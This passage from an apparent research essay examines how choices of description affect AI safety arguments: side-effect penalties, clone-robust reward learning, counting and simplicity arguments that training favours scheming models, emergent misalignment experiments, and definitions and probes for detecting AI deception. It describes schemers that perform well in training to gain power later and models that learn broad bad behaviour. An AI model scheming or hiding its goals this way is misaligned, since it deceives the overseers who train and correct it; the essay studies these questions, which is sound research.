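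In the discussion of an earlier draft, *Instrumental Convergence?*, Gallow agreed that there are more plans that involve gaining power, which makes the agent somewhat more likely to choose one. But such plans tend to be less predictable, which counts against them, and Gallow had no idea which effect would be larger. Thorstad adds that even a real preference for keeping options open need not be strong enough to cause a catastrophe.

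Dividing the worlds more finely can change Gallow's result about the bias against chance, but not the even odds between two acts. The even odds need only symmetry, so they hold under every partition. The bias depends on what Gallow calls the magnitude of an act, the square root of the sum of the squared probabilities of its possible worlds. An act that leads to one world for certain has a magnitude of 1. If we describe that world as four equally likely ones, the magnitude falls to 1/2.

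Suppose there are three acts, each with a certain result, and desires follow a normal distribution. Each act has a 33% chance of being the best. Dividing only the first act's result into four lowers that act's chance to 28%. Dividing all three results in the same way leaves the chances equal, so the inequality comes from describing some outcomes in more detail than others. People do this all the time because they know and care more about some outcomes than others.

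### Penalties for side effects

Some researchers have tried to make agents safer by penalising them for changing the world more than their task requires. Victoria Krakovna and colleagues proposed *relative reachability*, which compares the agent's situation with a baseline, such as what would have happened if it had done nothing. The penalty is the average loss of reachability over all states.

Suppose a robot can clear its path by breaking a vase, which makes one of ten states unreachable, or by jamming a door, which makes two unreachable. The penalties are 0.1 and 0.2, so it breaks the vase. If the state description also records nine positions for the unbroken vase, there are 18 states. The penalty for breaking the vase is now 9/18, or 0.5, and the penalty for jamming the door is 2/18, or about 0.11, so the robot jams the door. Giving each state a weight, and dividing the weight whenever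 a state is divided, would restore invariance, as a default distribution does for optimisation. But someone would then have to specify how much the vase matters compared with the door, and a general penalty was meant to avoid listing what matters.

Turner and colleagues' *attainable utility preservation* penalises changes in how well the agent could pursue a set of auxiliary reward functions, compared with doing nothing. If those functions are fixed and give the nine vase positions the same reward, dividing the state makes no difference. If each state gets its own random reward, the partition matters again, because the best of nine random rewards is usually higher than a single one. The list of auxiliary functions raises the same problem, because including one function twice doubles its effect on the total penalty. Taking the largest change instead of the total would remove the effect of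 exact duplicates, but one new function could then determine the whole penalty.

Neither method can penalise damage that the description leaves out. If no state or auxiliary reward depends on the vase, breaking it costs nothing.

### Near-duplicate answers in preference data

Language models are often trained with reward functions learned from people's choices between pairs of answers. The usual method assumes the model of noisy choice from the previous section and finds the rewards that make the observed choices most probable. The set of answers is also a partition, and nobody designs it carefully. It may contain twenty versions of one answer and only one of another.

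Suppose 70% of annotators rank three answers C, A, B, from best to worst, and the other 30% rank them B, C, A. If every pair is compared equally often, A's fitted reward is 0.16 higher than B's. If we add a copy of C that everyone considers equally good, and again compare every pair equally often, B's fitted reward is 0.27 higher than A's, although 70% of annotators still prefer A to B.

This happens because no single set of rewards fits both groups, so the method produces a compromise between them. A always loses to C, while B beats C 30% of the time, and the copy makes those comparisons count twice. If everyone's choices followed one reward function exactly as the method assumes, and data were unlimited, the copy would make no difference.

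Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025), in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, call the missing property robustness to approximate clones. Adding an answer nearly identical to an existing one should change the learned reward function only slightly. They prove that the standard method, maximum likelihood with a penalty on extreme rewards, lacks this property. They then give an answer less weight when the data contain many similar answers, and prove that this weighted method is robust. In the example, C and its copy would each get half the weight, and A would again be ahead by 0.16.

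The weights require a measure of similarity between answers, and choosing that measure introduces a new convention. For example, two medical answers that differ only by the word "not" share almost all their words but have very different meanings. If the measure treats them as clones, the method will give each too little weight.

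## Do arguments that training favours scheming depend on how goals are counted?

Training rewards a model for its behaviour, and very different goals can lead to the same behaviour. Some researchers argue that this makes scheming likely, because many more goals would lead a model to scheme than would lead it to behave well for other reasons. As with the reward functions that favour staying on, the conclusion depends on what one counts and how one weights each item.

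### Two counting arguments

*Scheming AIs* (Carlsmith 2023) defines a schemer as a model that tries to do well in training in order to gain power later, for itself or other AIs. An *episode* is the period whose outcomes training directly rewards or punishes. If training rewards a model for collecting gold coins in ten-minute episodes, a model that wants gold coins during the episode will do well. So will a model that wants to maximize paperclips over all time, if it concludes that doing well now will help it make paperclips later.

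Carlsmith sets out what he calls the strict counting argument:

1. Models that aren't schemers need fairly specific goals to get high reward.
2. Schemers can have a very wide range of goals beyond the episode and still get high reward, provided that scheming is a good strategy.
3. In this sense, there are "more" schemers that get high reward than non-schemers that do.
4. So, other things equal, we should expect training to select a schemer.

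Carlsmith hesitates over step 4, because training might favour one whole class of models over the other. He gives more weight to a hazy counting argument:

1. There seem to be "lots of ways" for a model to end up a schemer and still get high reward, assuming that scheming is a good strategy for pursuing long-term goals.
2. So, without some further account of why training won't select a schemer, the possibility should get substantial weight.

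He admits that this is "not especially principled", but he still gives it weight. Based on this and other arguments, he estimates a probability of about 25% that standard training of a capable, goal-directed model that understands its own situation would produce a schemer.

To explain the problem with step 4, Carlsmith imagines that Bob goes out to eat in a city with ten Chinese restaurants for every Mexican one. If every restaurant is equally likely and there are no other cuisines, the chance that Bob ate Chinese food is 10/11, or 91%. If both cuisines are equally likely, it is 50%. Carlsmith notes that there seem to be infinitely many goals, so instead of a literal count, the argument needs a measure, which is a rule that gives each set of goals a weight.

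Even an enormous ratio of schemer-like goals to other goals might not matter much. Carlsmith supposes that the ratio is 2<sup>100</sup> to 1 and that each step of training can rule out half of the remaining possibilities. A hundred steps would then be enough to overcome the ratio, and training a large model may take more than a million.

### The principle of indifference

Both calculations about Bob use the principle of indifference, which gives possibilities equal probability when there is no reason to favour any of them. The result depends on how the possibilities are divided up. For the square tiles in the previous section, with sides of up to 1 metre, the chance of a side under 50 centimetres is 1/2 if all lengths are equally likely, but 1/4 if all areas are equally likely.

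The best-known example is Joseph Bertrand's paradox. Draw a random chord, a straight line between two points on a circle. What is the chance that it is longer than the side of an equilateral triangle whose corners lie on the circle? A chord is longer than that side if it passes within half a radius of the centre. There are at least three ways to pick one at random:

| What is equally likely | Chance of a long chord |
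|---|---|
| Every pair of endpoints on the circle | 1/3 |
| Every distance from the centre, up to the radius | 1/2 |
| Every midpoint inside the circle | 1/4 |

In 1973 the physicist Edwin Jaynes argued from symmetry that the answer is 1/2. Because the question gives no size or position for the circle, the answer should stay the same if someone enlarges the circle or moves it slightly. Suppose someone throws straws onto a floor from far away, and we consider only those that land in one direction. Moving the circle sideways adds the same amount to each straw's distance from the centre, if distances on one side count as negative. The distribution of distances stays the same under every such shift only if all distances are equally likely. Jaynes and a colleague threw straws at a circle on the floor, and the results fitted this prediction.

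Jaynes treats moving the circle as an admissible re-encoding, which is reasonable for straws. But if someone picks the endpoints by spinning a pointer at the centre twice, the chance is 1/3, and moving the circle without the pointer would change the procedure. The symmetry therefore depends on knowledge of how the chord was made.

The same approach gives only limited help with goals. If training never involves paperclips or staples, swapping the two might not affect it, which would be a reason to give "paperclips over all time" and "staples over all time" equal weight. But swapping "paperclips over all time" with "gold coins during the episode" would affect training, because training rewards coins. Symmetry can therefore justify equal weights among some schemers' goals, but it doesn't determine their weight relative to other goals, which step 4 requires.

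### Would the same argument show that networks memorise?

Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, object that an argument of the same form leads to the false conclusion that we should expect training to produce a network that *overfits*, meaning it does well on its training data but badly on new data. The reasoning is that a network must compute a fairly specific function to generalise, whereas an overfitting network can do almost anything on new data, so there are "more" networks that overfit.

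They apply this to a network that learned to add two four-digit numbers. There are 100 million possible pairs and 19,999 possible sums, so about 10<sup>430,096,561</sup> functions fit all 992 training examples. The share of these functions that get more than half of the remaining sums right is too small for their software to calculate, but it can be estimated with logarithms as roughly one in 10<sup>185,000,000</sup>. Yet the network learned to add numbers it had not seen.

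The network can also learn the bad solutions. Belrose and Pope describe an experiment in which Tom Goldstein and colleagues trained networks to fit the training data but fail on other data. They found such networks close to the ones that ordinary training produces. The ordinary network got 98.5% of test cases right, while the nearby bad ones did little better than chance.

Belrose and Pope conclude that the principle of indifference is invalid and that the probability of scheming arising spontaneously is perhaps 0.1% or less. They also consider the philosopher Michael Huemer's restricted version, which applies the principle only to variables that explain the others. This version could still support the argument that training favours scheming if a model had a separate "goal slot" whose contents explained its behaviour. But they expect training to produce a collection of habits instead, with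 goals as a convenient way of describing them. Carlsmith replied that people do seem to have goals that explain what they do, such as buying a plane ticket because they want to go to New York.

In the discussion of their essay, Evan Hubinger and others replied that Belrose and Pope had counted the wrong things. Training selects weights, and many settings of the weights can compute the same function. As a toy example, suppose every program is 20 bits long and the computer ignores any unused bits at the end. If a general rule takes 5 bits, the other 15 can be anything, so 2<sup>15</sup> = 32,768 programs implement it. If a table of memorised answers takes 15 bits, only 32 programs implement it. Even if 500 different tables fit the data, the rule has about twice as many programs as all the tables together.

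So counting programs can predict generalisation where counting functions predicts overfitting. I think this answers the parallel argument but does not justify step 4, which requires an estimate of how many weight settings produce schemers. Nobody in the exchange provided one.

Carlsmith replied that good generalisation shows that training favours some property, but we can draw a conclusion about scheming only if we name that property and show that schemers lack it. Similarly, we can't infer where Bob eats from the fact that he prefers golf to the cinema. A schemer doesn't obviously overfit, since it can pursue the same goal in training and afterwards.

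Another commenter on the essay points to a video game experiment in which a coin was always at the right-hand end during training, and the AI learned to go right rather than to collect the coin. Moving the coin in a couple of percent of the training games fixed this, even though countless strange goals would still have fitted the data. Steven Byrnes replied that this AI was not capable of scheming. If an AI can scheme, he argued, almost any goal is compatible with perfect training behaviour, so more varied training data would not rule those goals out.

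### Weighting goals by simplicity

If training favours simplicity, there is a different argument for scheming. A schemer can have almost any long-term goal, so training can produce a schemer with a very simple one. A goal such as being honest and helpful may be much more complicated.

A goal can be short in one description language and long in another. In a language whose basic terms come from physics, "maximise hydrogen" might take 10 bits and "be honest" 1,000, because the description must first define minds and beliefs. In a language based on everyday human concepts, "be honest" might take 10 bits and "maximise hydrogen" 40. A prior that halves a goal's weight for each extra bit would favour hydrogen by 2<sup>990</sup> to 1 in the first language and honesty by 2<sup>30</sup> to 1 in the second. The invariance theorem for Kolmogorov complexity allows both results, because it bounds the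 difference in description length only by the length of a translator between the languages, which can be long.

Carlsmith therefore separates several meanings of simplicity. One is the length of a program that does what the network does, which depends on the programming language. He prefers another, the number of the network's own parameters that an algorithm uses, because it needs no outside language. He also warns against calling a hypothesis simple just because it is probable, because "training favours simple goals" would then be true whatever training favours.

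The advantage of a simple goal looks small when measured in parameters. Carlsmith assumes that a model with a trillion parameters uses at most 1% of them to represent 10,000 concepts like honesty. Each concept then takes at most about a million parameters, or a millionth of the total. A schemer saves less than that, because it also has to understand honesty to fake it. It saves only on the pointer that connects a concept to the schemer's motivation. If the model has 2<sup>50</sup> concepts, 50 bits can point to any of them.

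However, a schemer has to work out that it should do well in training. In what Carlsmith calls a toy calculation, this takes 10 of the 10,000 steps of reasoning a network can do, or 0.1%. He guesses that this is a bigger disadvantage than the extra complexity of an honest goal.

Whether 50 bits is small depends on how simplicity affects training. If simplicity matters only because it frees up parameters for other uses, saving 50 out of a trillion hardly matters. If each extra bit halves a goal's prior probability, a 50-bit difference changes that probability by a factor of about 10<sup>15</sup>. Carlsmith distinguishes these two roles but does not settle which one applies.

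### Does the network supply the language?

A network has something like a description language. Its *parameter-function map* takes each setting of the weights to the function the network computes with those weights. If we choose the weights at random, some functions come up far more often than others, and we could call those functions simple for that network.

Take a single unit with two inputs, each either off or on. It multiplies each input by a weight, adds a third number called the bias, and outputs 1 if the total is positive and 0 otherwise. There are 16 possible functions from two such inputs to a yes-or-no output. Suppose we draw both weights and the bias independently from a standard normal distribution. The probabilities also depend on whether we write "off" as 0 or as −1:

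| Function | Off is 0, on is 1 | Off is −1, on is 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Always output 1 | 27.7% | 10.8% |
| Copy the first input | 4.8% | 10.8% |
| Output 1 only if both inputs are on | 1.5% | 4.4% |
| Output 1 if exactly one input is on | 0% | 0% |

A uniform count of functions would give each of them 6.25%. The unit's actual distribution over functions is far from uniform, but it changes with the encoding of the inputs. A constant output is almost six times as likely as copying an input under the first encoding, and equally likely under the second. We could cancel this effect by changing the distribution of the weights to match, but engineers usually don't. The two encodings therefore amount to two different learners. Once a particular network is built, its language is a fact about that network, but there is no single language for all networks.

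Larger networks also tend to favour functions that look simple by independent standards. Carlsmith describes work by Chris Mingard and others on networks that map several yes-or-no inputs to one output. Random weights were more likely to produce functions with low Lempel-Ziv complexity, a measure of how well a string compresses. Similarly, a theoretical result called the Levin bound limits the probability of a function *f* to at most 2<sup>−*K*(*f*) + *c*</sup>, where *K*(*f*) is its Kolmogorov complexity and *c* doesn't depend on *f*. Carlsmith suspects that this bound is close to trivial, since one can read any prior as a preference for simplicity. The experiments are more informative, because the compression method was not designed around the network.

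*Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (Mingard et al., 2025) found that, in the networks it studied, this bias towards simple functions was strong enough to cancel out the vastly greater number of complex ones. Combining the bias with how well each function fitted the data predicted which functions training would find. Increasing the spread of the initial weights weakened the bias and made the networks worse at learning simple functions, so the spread of the weights is also part of the language.

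These experiments used small networks and simple functions, so they don't show whether the bias favours schemers. Belrose and Pope argue that it does not. They say networks tend to learn functions whose outputs change little when their inputs change slightly, while a schemer must change its behaviour dramatically when it notices subtle signs that it could escape. That is the kind of argument Carlsmith asked for, but it depends on how the network represents those signs. A sign that is subtle in the text might change the network's internal activity a lot.

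### From flatness to the learning coefficient

If training tends to find functions that many settings of the weights produce, it seems natural to measure the volume of those settings. Researchers have long used flatness as a local version of this measure, but the rescaling Dinh and colleagues described in 2017 changes flatness without changing what the network does.

Singular learning theory, which Sumio Watanabe developed, uses the rate at which the volume shrinks instead. Let *K*(*w*) be how much worse the weights *w* predict, on average, than the best available weights. Let *V*(*t*) be the prior probability of all weights with *K*(*w*) < *t*. The learning coefficient is

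λ = lim<sub>*t*→0</sub> log *V*(*t*) / log *t*,

so *V*(*t*) shrinks roughly like *t*<sup>λ</sup>.

In the first section's example, a network with weights *u* and *v* has an error of (*uv* − 1)². If *K* equals this error, the good weights form a strip along the curve *uv* = 1. The strip is about seven times as wide at *u* = 1, *v* = 1 as at *u* = 10, *v* = 0.1. But when *t* falls by a factor of four, the width halves in both places, so λ is 1/2 at both. If only one pair of weights were best and *K* rose quadratically in every direction, the good region would be a small ellipse whose area shrinks in proportion to *t*, and λ would be 1. In ordinary cases like this second one, λ is half the number of parameters, so researchers read it as measuring how many parameters the solution effectively uses.

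The learning coefficient stays the same under any smooth change of parameters that has a smooth inverse. Over a bounded region, such a change stretches or shrinks volumes by factors that lie between two positive constants. If the prior density also lies between two positive constants before and after the change, *V*(*t*) changes by at most a constant factor. Its logarithm then changes by at most a constant, which becomes negligible compared with log *t* as *t* goes to zero.

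λ can change when these conditions fail. Suppose *K* = *w*² and all values of *w* between −1 and 1 are equally likely, so that λ = 1/2. If we write *w* = *x*³ and make all values of *x* between −1 and 1 equally likely instead, then *K* = *x*<sup>6</sup> and λ = 1/6. The inverse, a cube root, is infinitely steep at zero, and the new prior puts much more weight near *w* = 0. If we carried the old prior over to *x* instead, λ would stay at 1/2, because *V*(*t*) would be the same probability written in terms of *x*.

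### How the learning coefficient relates to program length

Consider a Bayesian learner that starts with a prior over the weights and sees *n* independent data points. Let *Z*<sub>n</sub> be the probability it gives to all the data, averaged over the prior. Watanabe proved that, under certain conditions,

−log *Z*<sub>n</sub> = *nL*<sub>n</sub> + λ log *n* − (*m* − 1) log log *n* + a bounded term,

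where *L*<sub>n</sub> is the average loss of the best weights and *m* is a whole number that describes the shape of the set of best weights. (The last term is random, but its typical size doesn't grow with *n*.) The left side is also the length of an ideal code for the data, in units of about 1.44 bits. Reducing λ from 1 to 1/2 shortens the code for a million data points by about 10 bits, which makes the data about 1,000 times as probable.

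Two recent results connect this to description length. Urdshals and colleagues (2025) built a code that first describes a distribution in the model and then uses it to encode the data. Troiani and Murfet (2026) explain in *Solomonoff Induction and Singular Integrals* that the code's excess length has the same λ log *n* and log log *n* terms if the data come from a distribution in the model.

Troiani and Murfet extend the idea to the universal prior. They construct a single program that uses random bits to imitate the Bayesian learner:

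1. It starts with the whole space of weights as one cell.
2. Before producing the *t*-th data point, it divides the cell and moves to one of the parts at random, with probabilities from the prior. It repeats this until moving within the cell can change the log-probability of a data point by at most 1/*t*².
3. It produces a data point using the weights at the cell's centre, then returns to step 2.

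The total error in log-probability is at most 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … = π²/6, so the program gives any data a probability within a factor of about 5.2 of *Z*<sub>n</sub>. The universal prior includes this program, so its code length for the data is at most Watanabe's expression plus a constant. Changing the reference machine changes the constant but not λ.

The proof assumes that the possible weights lie in a bounded region and that the model's probabilities are computable, change at a limited rate as the weights vary, and never fall below some fixed positive number. The step that introduces λ also requires Watanabe's conditions, including independent data and a model that depends analytically (that is, very smoothly) on its weights.

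The result is only an upper bound, because the universal prior may contain a much better program for the same data. It therefore doesn't show that a network with a low learning coefficient has a short program, or the reverse. The constant can also exceed λ log *n* at realistic values of *n*, since log *n* grows slowly. Applying this to scheming would require measuring λ for a schemer and a comparable non-schemer, then showing that ordinary training favours the lower value as a Bayesian learner would.

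### Why broad misalignment is easier to learn than narrow

Researchers have made this kind of comparison for a simpler pair of behaviours. Further training on harmful examples from one narrow area can make a language model behave badly in many others, an effect called *emergent misalignment*. Ed Turner, Anna Soligo and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Misalignment is Hard, Emergent Misalignment is Easy*, asked why the model doesn't learn just the narrow behaviour. (This is not the Turner who proved the theorems about power-seeking.)

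A model trained on 6,000 examples of bad medical advice gave bad answers to about 60% of medical questions and misaligned answers to about 40% of general ones. Adding good advice on other subjects until only a sixth of the data was bad advice didn't prevent the broad misalignment. Adding enough to prevent it also reduced the rate of bad medical advice to less than 5%.

Training succeeded when it included a penalty on the relative entropy between the new model's answers and the original model's answers on other subjects. The resulting model gave bad medical advice up to 65% of the time and no misaligned answers to the general questions. The narrow solution therefore exists, but training doesn't produce it without the penalty.

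Soligo and colleagues compared the two solutions in three forms. One was a steering vector, a fixed list of numbers added to the model's internal activity at one layer. The others were two sizes of adapter, a small set of trainable weights added to a layer. They made three comparisons:

- *Efficiency* is the ability to reach a low loss with small parameters. They scaled each solution up and down and measured its loss on the medical training data at each size. The broad solution reached a lower loss, usually at a smaller size.
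- *Stability* is resistance to noise. They replaced the parameters *x* with √(1 − ε²)*x* + ε*y*, where *y* is random noise at right angles to *x*. The narrow solution's loss rose faster as ε increased.
- They also removed the penalty from the narrow solution and continued training. The model became broadly misaligned again.

A commenter pointed out that the penalty gave the narrow model a second objective, which usually worsens performance on the first, so the lower loss is less surprising than it looks. I think the return to broad misalignment is the stronger evidence, because the model could have improved its medical loss while staying narrow.

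Soligo and colleagues did not test whether their measures change when the same model is written with different parameters. The smaller adapter is the product of a column of weights *B* and a row of weights *A*, so multiplying *B* by 10 and dividing *A* by 10 leaves the model unchanged. If each starts with a length of 1, their combined length rises from 1.4 to 10, while the size of their product stays the same. This rescaling therefore changes an efficiency measure based on the separate parameters but not one based on the product. It also leaves the noise test unchanged if the noise in each part is proportional to that part's size. The larger adapter has 32 columns and 32 rows, which one can mix in many ways without changing the product, and some of these ways would change the effect of the noise. The lowest loss that each solution reaches when scaled is the same however the parameters are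 written, because loss depends only on the model's predictions.

However, training also depends on the choice of parameters. In the example with *u* and *v*, a small training step near *u* = 10, *v* = 0.1 changes the product about 50 times as much as a step near *u* = 1, *v* = 1 with the same learning rate and error. Parameter size and stability may therefore help explain what training finds, if researchers measure them in the parameters that training adjusts. They would then explain the outcome of that training method, but would not show that broad misalignment is simpler in every description.

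One author suggests that the narrow model does worse because it has to decide whether each question is medical, and a confident mistake adds a lot to its loss. Suppose the broad model always gives the training answer a probability of 60%, for an average loss of 0.51. If the narrow model gives it 70% in 95 cases out of 100 but only 0.1% in the other five, its average loss is 0.68. This is still a hypothesis, and it doesn't explain why the original model had such a convenient representation of general bad behaviour. Commenters suggested that the text it learned from often describes people who are bad in many ways at once. If so, "behave badly" is short in the model's language because of its training data, and "behave badly only about medicine" needs an extra condition.

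*What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026) supports the link between low loss and broad misalignment, at least for one model and one subject. None of the 29 learning schedules it tested improved broad alignment while keeping the training loss as low. These results count against Belrose and Pope's claim that deep learning is strongly biased towards generalising as people want. They are not evidence of scheming, though, since the models gave their bad answers openly.

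Measurements of emergent misalignment also depend on conventions. Whether the misalignment counts as "broad" depends on how one divides questions into subjects, and Soligo accepts that whether emergent misalignment exists is partly a matter of definition. Soligo's group divides questions by meaning, so going from bad medical advice to bad answers on other topics counts as crossing into a new domain. Someone who treats all requests for advice as one domain would find less to explain. *When Does Interleaving Prevent Emergent Misalignment?* (2026) also found that making the test questions longer substantially changed how misaligned the same models appeared.

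## Does a definition of deception depend on the choice of variables?

The models in the emergent misalignment experiments gave their bad answers openly, whereas a schemer would hide its goals. Checking whether a model is hiding its goals requires a definition of deception. Some definitions depend on whether the speaker's words are false, and others on what the audience comes to believe. A change of encoding affects these two kinds of definition differently.

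### False words and false beliefs

Suppose a garrison is either strong or weak, and sends its enemy the message "strong" or "weak". An honest garrison sends the message that matches its state. If we swap the names of the two messages in both the garrison's orders and the enemy's code book, the honest garrison sends "weak" when it is strong, the enemy takes this as a sign of strength, and everyone acts as before.

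If deceiving means sending messages that are false in ordinary English, the garrison has gone from never deceiving to always deceiving. A definition based on causing false beliefs is unaffected, because the enemy still believes the truth. A definition based on falsehood can also be unaffected, but only if it takes the meanings of the messages as an input and those meanings are swapped along with the names. Supplying the meanings is easy with a code book but harder when nobody has written them down, as with a code that two copies of a language model develop in training.

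The two kinds of definition also classify some ordinary speech differently. For example, an actor says false things without deceiving the audience, and a carefully chosen true statement can mislead.

### Deception in a causal game

In 2023, Francis Rhys Ward and colleagues proposed a definition based on belief that refers only to behaviour. It applies to causal games, which are diagrams whose arrows link chance events, agents' decisions and payoffs. Sahbane, Ward and Åslund (2023), in *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception*, illustrate it with a game much like the one above, except that the garrison signals by what it does:

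- The garrison is strong with a probability of 90%. It knows its own strength, but the enemy doesn't.
- It either defends or retreats. It gets 1 point for the action that suits it (defending if strong, retreating if weak) and 2 points if the enemy doesn't attack.
- The enemy sees what the garrison does, then decides whether to attack. It gets 1 point for attacking a weak garrison or leaving a strong one alone.

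In equilibrium, the garrison always defends, and the enemy would attack only if it retreated. An honest garrison would retreat when weak. By Ward's definition, a weak garrison that defends deceives the enemy about the proposition "the garrison is strong" if three conditions hold:

1. *Intention.* The garrison intentionally causes the enemy's decision. Roughly, if that decision were certain anyway, the garrison would be willing to switch to the honest policy.
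2. *False belief.* The enemy believes the proposition, and it is false. An agent believes a proposition if it acts as though it had observed that the proposition was true, and would have acted differently if it had observed that it was false.
3. *No shared mistake.* The garrison doesn't believe the proposition itself.

All three conditions hold here. The enemy stays away, as it would from a garrison it knew to be strong, and it would have attacked one it knew to be weak. Oddly, the third condition holds because the garrison defends whether it is strong or weak, and so by this definition has no belief about its own strength.

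### Renaming, splitting and merging

Renaming the actions is harmless, because if we swap the words "defend" and "retreat" everywhere in the game, including the payoffs, each condition still compares the same actions.

Splitting an action into two can change whether a case counts as deception. Suppose that an enemy who doesn't attack can either go home or stay away but leave a scout behind. After seeing the garrison defend, the enemy leaves a scout, because one garrison in ten is weak. It would have gone home if it had observed that the garrison was strong. If the model records only whether the enemy attacks, the enemy acts as though it had observed strength, so it falsely believes the garrison is strong and has been deceived. This is no longer true once the model also records the scout, because the enemy would have acted differently had it observed strength. Under the definition, an agent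 believes something only if it acts as though it were certain, so the more finely we describe its actions, the less often an agent who is merely confident will count as believing.

Both models can be correct. *Causal Consistency of Structural Equation Models* (2017) gives conditions under which a coarse model and a detailed one both count as causal models of the same system. Broadly, each intervention (setting a variable from outside) in the coarse model must correspond to one in the detailed model, and both models must predict the same effects. The scout doesn't affect what happens to the garrison, so both models can predict that correctly even though the garrison counts as deceptive in only one of them.

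Some mergers fail such a test. In *Variable Definition and Causal Inference*, Spirtes gives the example of total cholesterol, the sum of one kind that causes heart attacks and another that prevents them. The effect of raising the total depends on which kind goes up, so "the effect of total cholesterol" is ambiguous, and a randomised experiment would not reveal the ambiguity.

### Mixing the variables

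We can also replace a variable with a combination of variables. Instead of recording whether the enemy attacks, we could record whether it *heeds the signal*, meaning it attacks if the garrison retreats and stays away if the garrison defends. This loses no information, because the garrison's action and whether the enemy heeded it together determine whether the enemy attacked.

The second and third conditions still hold, but the first does not. To test for intention, we make the enemy's actual decision certain and see whether the garrison would then do at least as well by being honest. These are its average payoffs:

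| What is certain | Always defend | Retreat when weak |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 2.9 | 2.8 |
| The enemy doesn't attack | 2.9 | 3.0 |
| The enemy heeds the signal | 2.9 | 2.8 |

If the enemy is sure to stay away, a weak garrison may as well retreat, so it was defending to prevent an attack. But if the enemy is sure to heed the signal, a weak garrison still has to defend, so it was not defending to make the enemy heed the signal. The verdict therefore changes from deception to no deception, although both sides behave exactly as before.

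This would also affect a proposed safeguard. Sahbane and colleagues test a method that removes the arrow from the garrison's action to the enemy's decision during training, so that the garrison can't learn to influence that decision. In the original variables, the garrison learns to be honest. If the decision is instead whether to heed the signal, the enemy still heeds it without the arrow, and the garrison still learns to defend when weak.

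*Equivalent Causal Models* (2020) proposes that two models with different variables are equivalent when they agree on all the essential causal information that their common variables can express. This definition does not help here, because the intention test concerns the one variable that the two descriptions don't share.

### What interventions can settle

It might seem that experiments could reveal the right variables. Spirtes shows why this is difficult with two particles whose positions, *P*<sub>1</sub> and *P*<sub>2</sub>, have nothing to do with each other. One can describe them equally well with

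*C* = 2*P*<sub>1</sub> + *P*<sub>2</sub> and *D* = *P*<sub>1</sub> + 2*P*<sub>2</sub>.

If the positions are 2 and 3, then *C* is 7 and *D* is 8. Moving the first particle to 0 changes *C* to 3 and *D* to 6, so an intervention on one position is an intervention on both of the new variables. Likewise, lowering *C* to 4 while keeping *D* at 8 moves both particles, to 0 and 4.

Spirtes accepts that the positions may be the real variables for particles, because particles are in different places and can be pushed separately. But he doesn't think this argument works for psychological traits, or for inflation and GDP, which don't occupy separate places. Eberhardt (2016), in *Green and grue causal variables*, extends the result to linear causal models in general and examines how far interventions or a preference for simpler systems can help choose between the descriptions.

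Once someone has chosen the variables, interventions can show which ones affect which others. But calling an action "an intervention on *C* alone" already assumes that *C* and *D* are the variables. Janzing and Garrido Mejia (2022), in *Phenomenological Causality*, try to avoid this circularity by starting from a list of elementary actions and defining causal structure so that each action changes only one mechanism. Someone still has to choose the list, which could include either bribing the enemy to stay at home or making it swear to heed the signal. An experiment would show how the garrison responds to each action, but not which one a definition of intention should use.

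Woodward (2015), in *The Problem of Variable Choice*, assumes that some choices of variables are better than others for causal analysis and defends several criteria for choosing. Dong, in *Well-Defined Interventions and Causal Variable Choice*, proposes that an intervention is well defined only if the effect of interest is well defined too. This suggests repairing the intention test by holding fixed the events that the suspected deceiver's payoff depends on. The garrison gets points when the enemy doesn't attack, and none for being heeded, so the test should hold attacks fixed. Attacks are the same events in both descriptions, so the verdict would be deception in both. I think this is a good reason to prefer the original variables, but it depends on knowing the payoffs, which nobody has written down for a language model.

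### Looking for truth inside a model

A definition based on belief requires some way to find out what a model believes, and a deceptive model's answers may not reveal it. Researchers have therefore tried to read beliefs from the network's internal activity with a *probe*, a simple classifier trained on that activity. Collin Burns and colleagues proposed a method called contrast-consistent search, which looks for a truth probe without being told which statements are true. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, describe how it works:

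1. Turn each question into a pair of texts, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No".
2. Record the network's activity on each text, and rescale the "Yes" and "No" groups separately so that the last word stands out less.
3. Train a probe that gives the two texts probabilities *p*<sup>+</sup> and *p*<sup>−</sup>, minimising the total over all pairs of (*p*<sup>+</sup> + *p*<sup>−</sup> − 1)² + min(*p*<sup>+</sup>, *p*<sup>−</sup>)².

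The first term is zero when the probabilities of a statement and its negation add up to 1. The second term penalizes the probe for assigning a probability of 1/2 to every statement. Probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 give a loss of 0.01, while 0.5 and 0.5 give 0.25.

Farquhar and colleagues prove that any yes-or-no feature of the questions can meet these conditions perfectly. For example, a probe could give the "Yes" text a probability of 1 and the "No" text 0 when the question has an even number of letters, and do the reverse otherwise. Each pair of probabilities adds up to 1 and contains a 0, so the loss is zero. There are 2<sup>100</sup> ways to sort 100 questions into true and false, and each has a probe with zero loss.

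A second theorem shows that, for any probe and any set of questions, replacing both probabilities in each question's pair with 1 minus the original leaves the loss unchanged, provided the loss is modified to treat 0 and 1 alike. The conditions are therefore invariant under swapping "true" and "false" separately for each question, which does not preserve truth. They fail because they are invariant under too many changes, which is the opposite of the intention test's problem.

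The theorems don't show that training would find these other probes, or that a simple probe could represent them. So Farquhar and colleagues ran experiments, mainly on Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters. They randomly added the word "Banana" to the end of half their prompts about film reviews and "Shed" to the other half. The added word doesn't affect whether a review is positive, but the probes' accuracy fell to 50%, no better than chance. Many of the probes had learned to tell "Banana" from "Shed" perfectly.

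In another test, the prompt included the opinion of someone called Alice, and the probes predicted Alice's opinion instead of the review's. Farquhar and colleagues point out that the probes may only have detected whether the word in Alice's opinion was the same as the word at the end of the text, rather than what Alice believed. That would be a mixed variable like "heeds the signal", which depends on whether two other variables match.

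More ordinary changes to the prompt also affected the probes. On questions that exploit common misconceptions, telling Chinchilla to interpret each question literally made the probes more accurate, though the effect was less systematic in other models. Farquhar and colleagues see no principled way to decide which prompt best brings out what a model knows.

### Why labelled cases are hard to obtain

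The alternative is to train probes on examples that people have labelled as honest or deceptive. In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue that we don't yet have the examples we need. They focus on strategic deception, in which a system tries to cause a false belief in order to achieve something, and describe three obstacles.

The first is that a simple habit can look like a strategy. A dog that whines at the door when it only wants to play may be trying to mislead its owner, or may have learned that whining opens doors. To tell which, we have to see what the dog does when its owner is clearly sceptical. The same goes for a model that has learned to give wrong answers to users called Alice.

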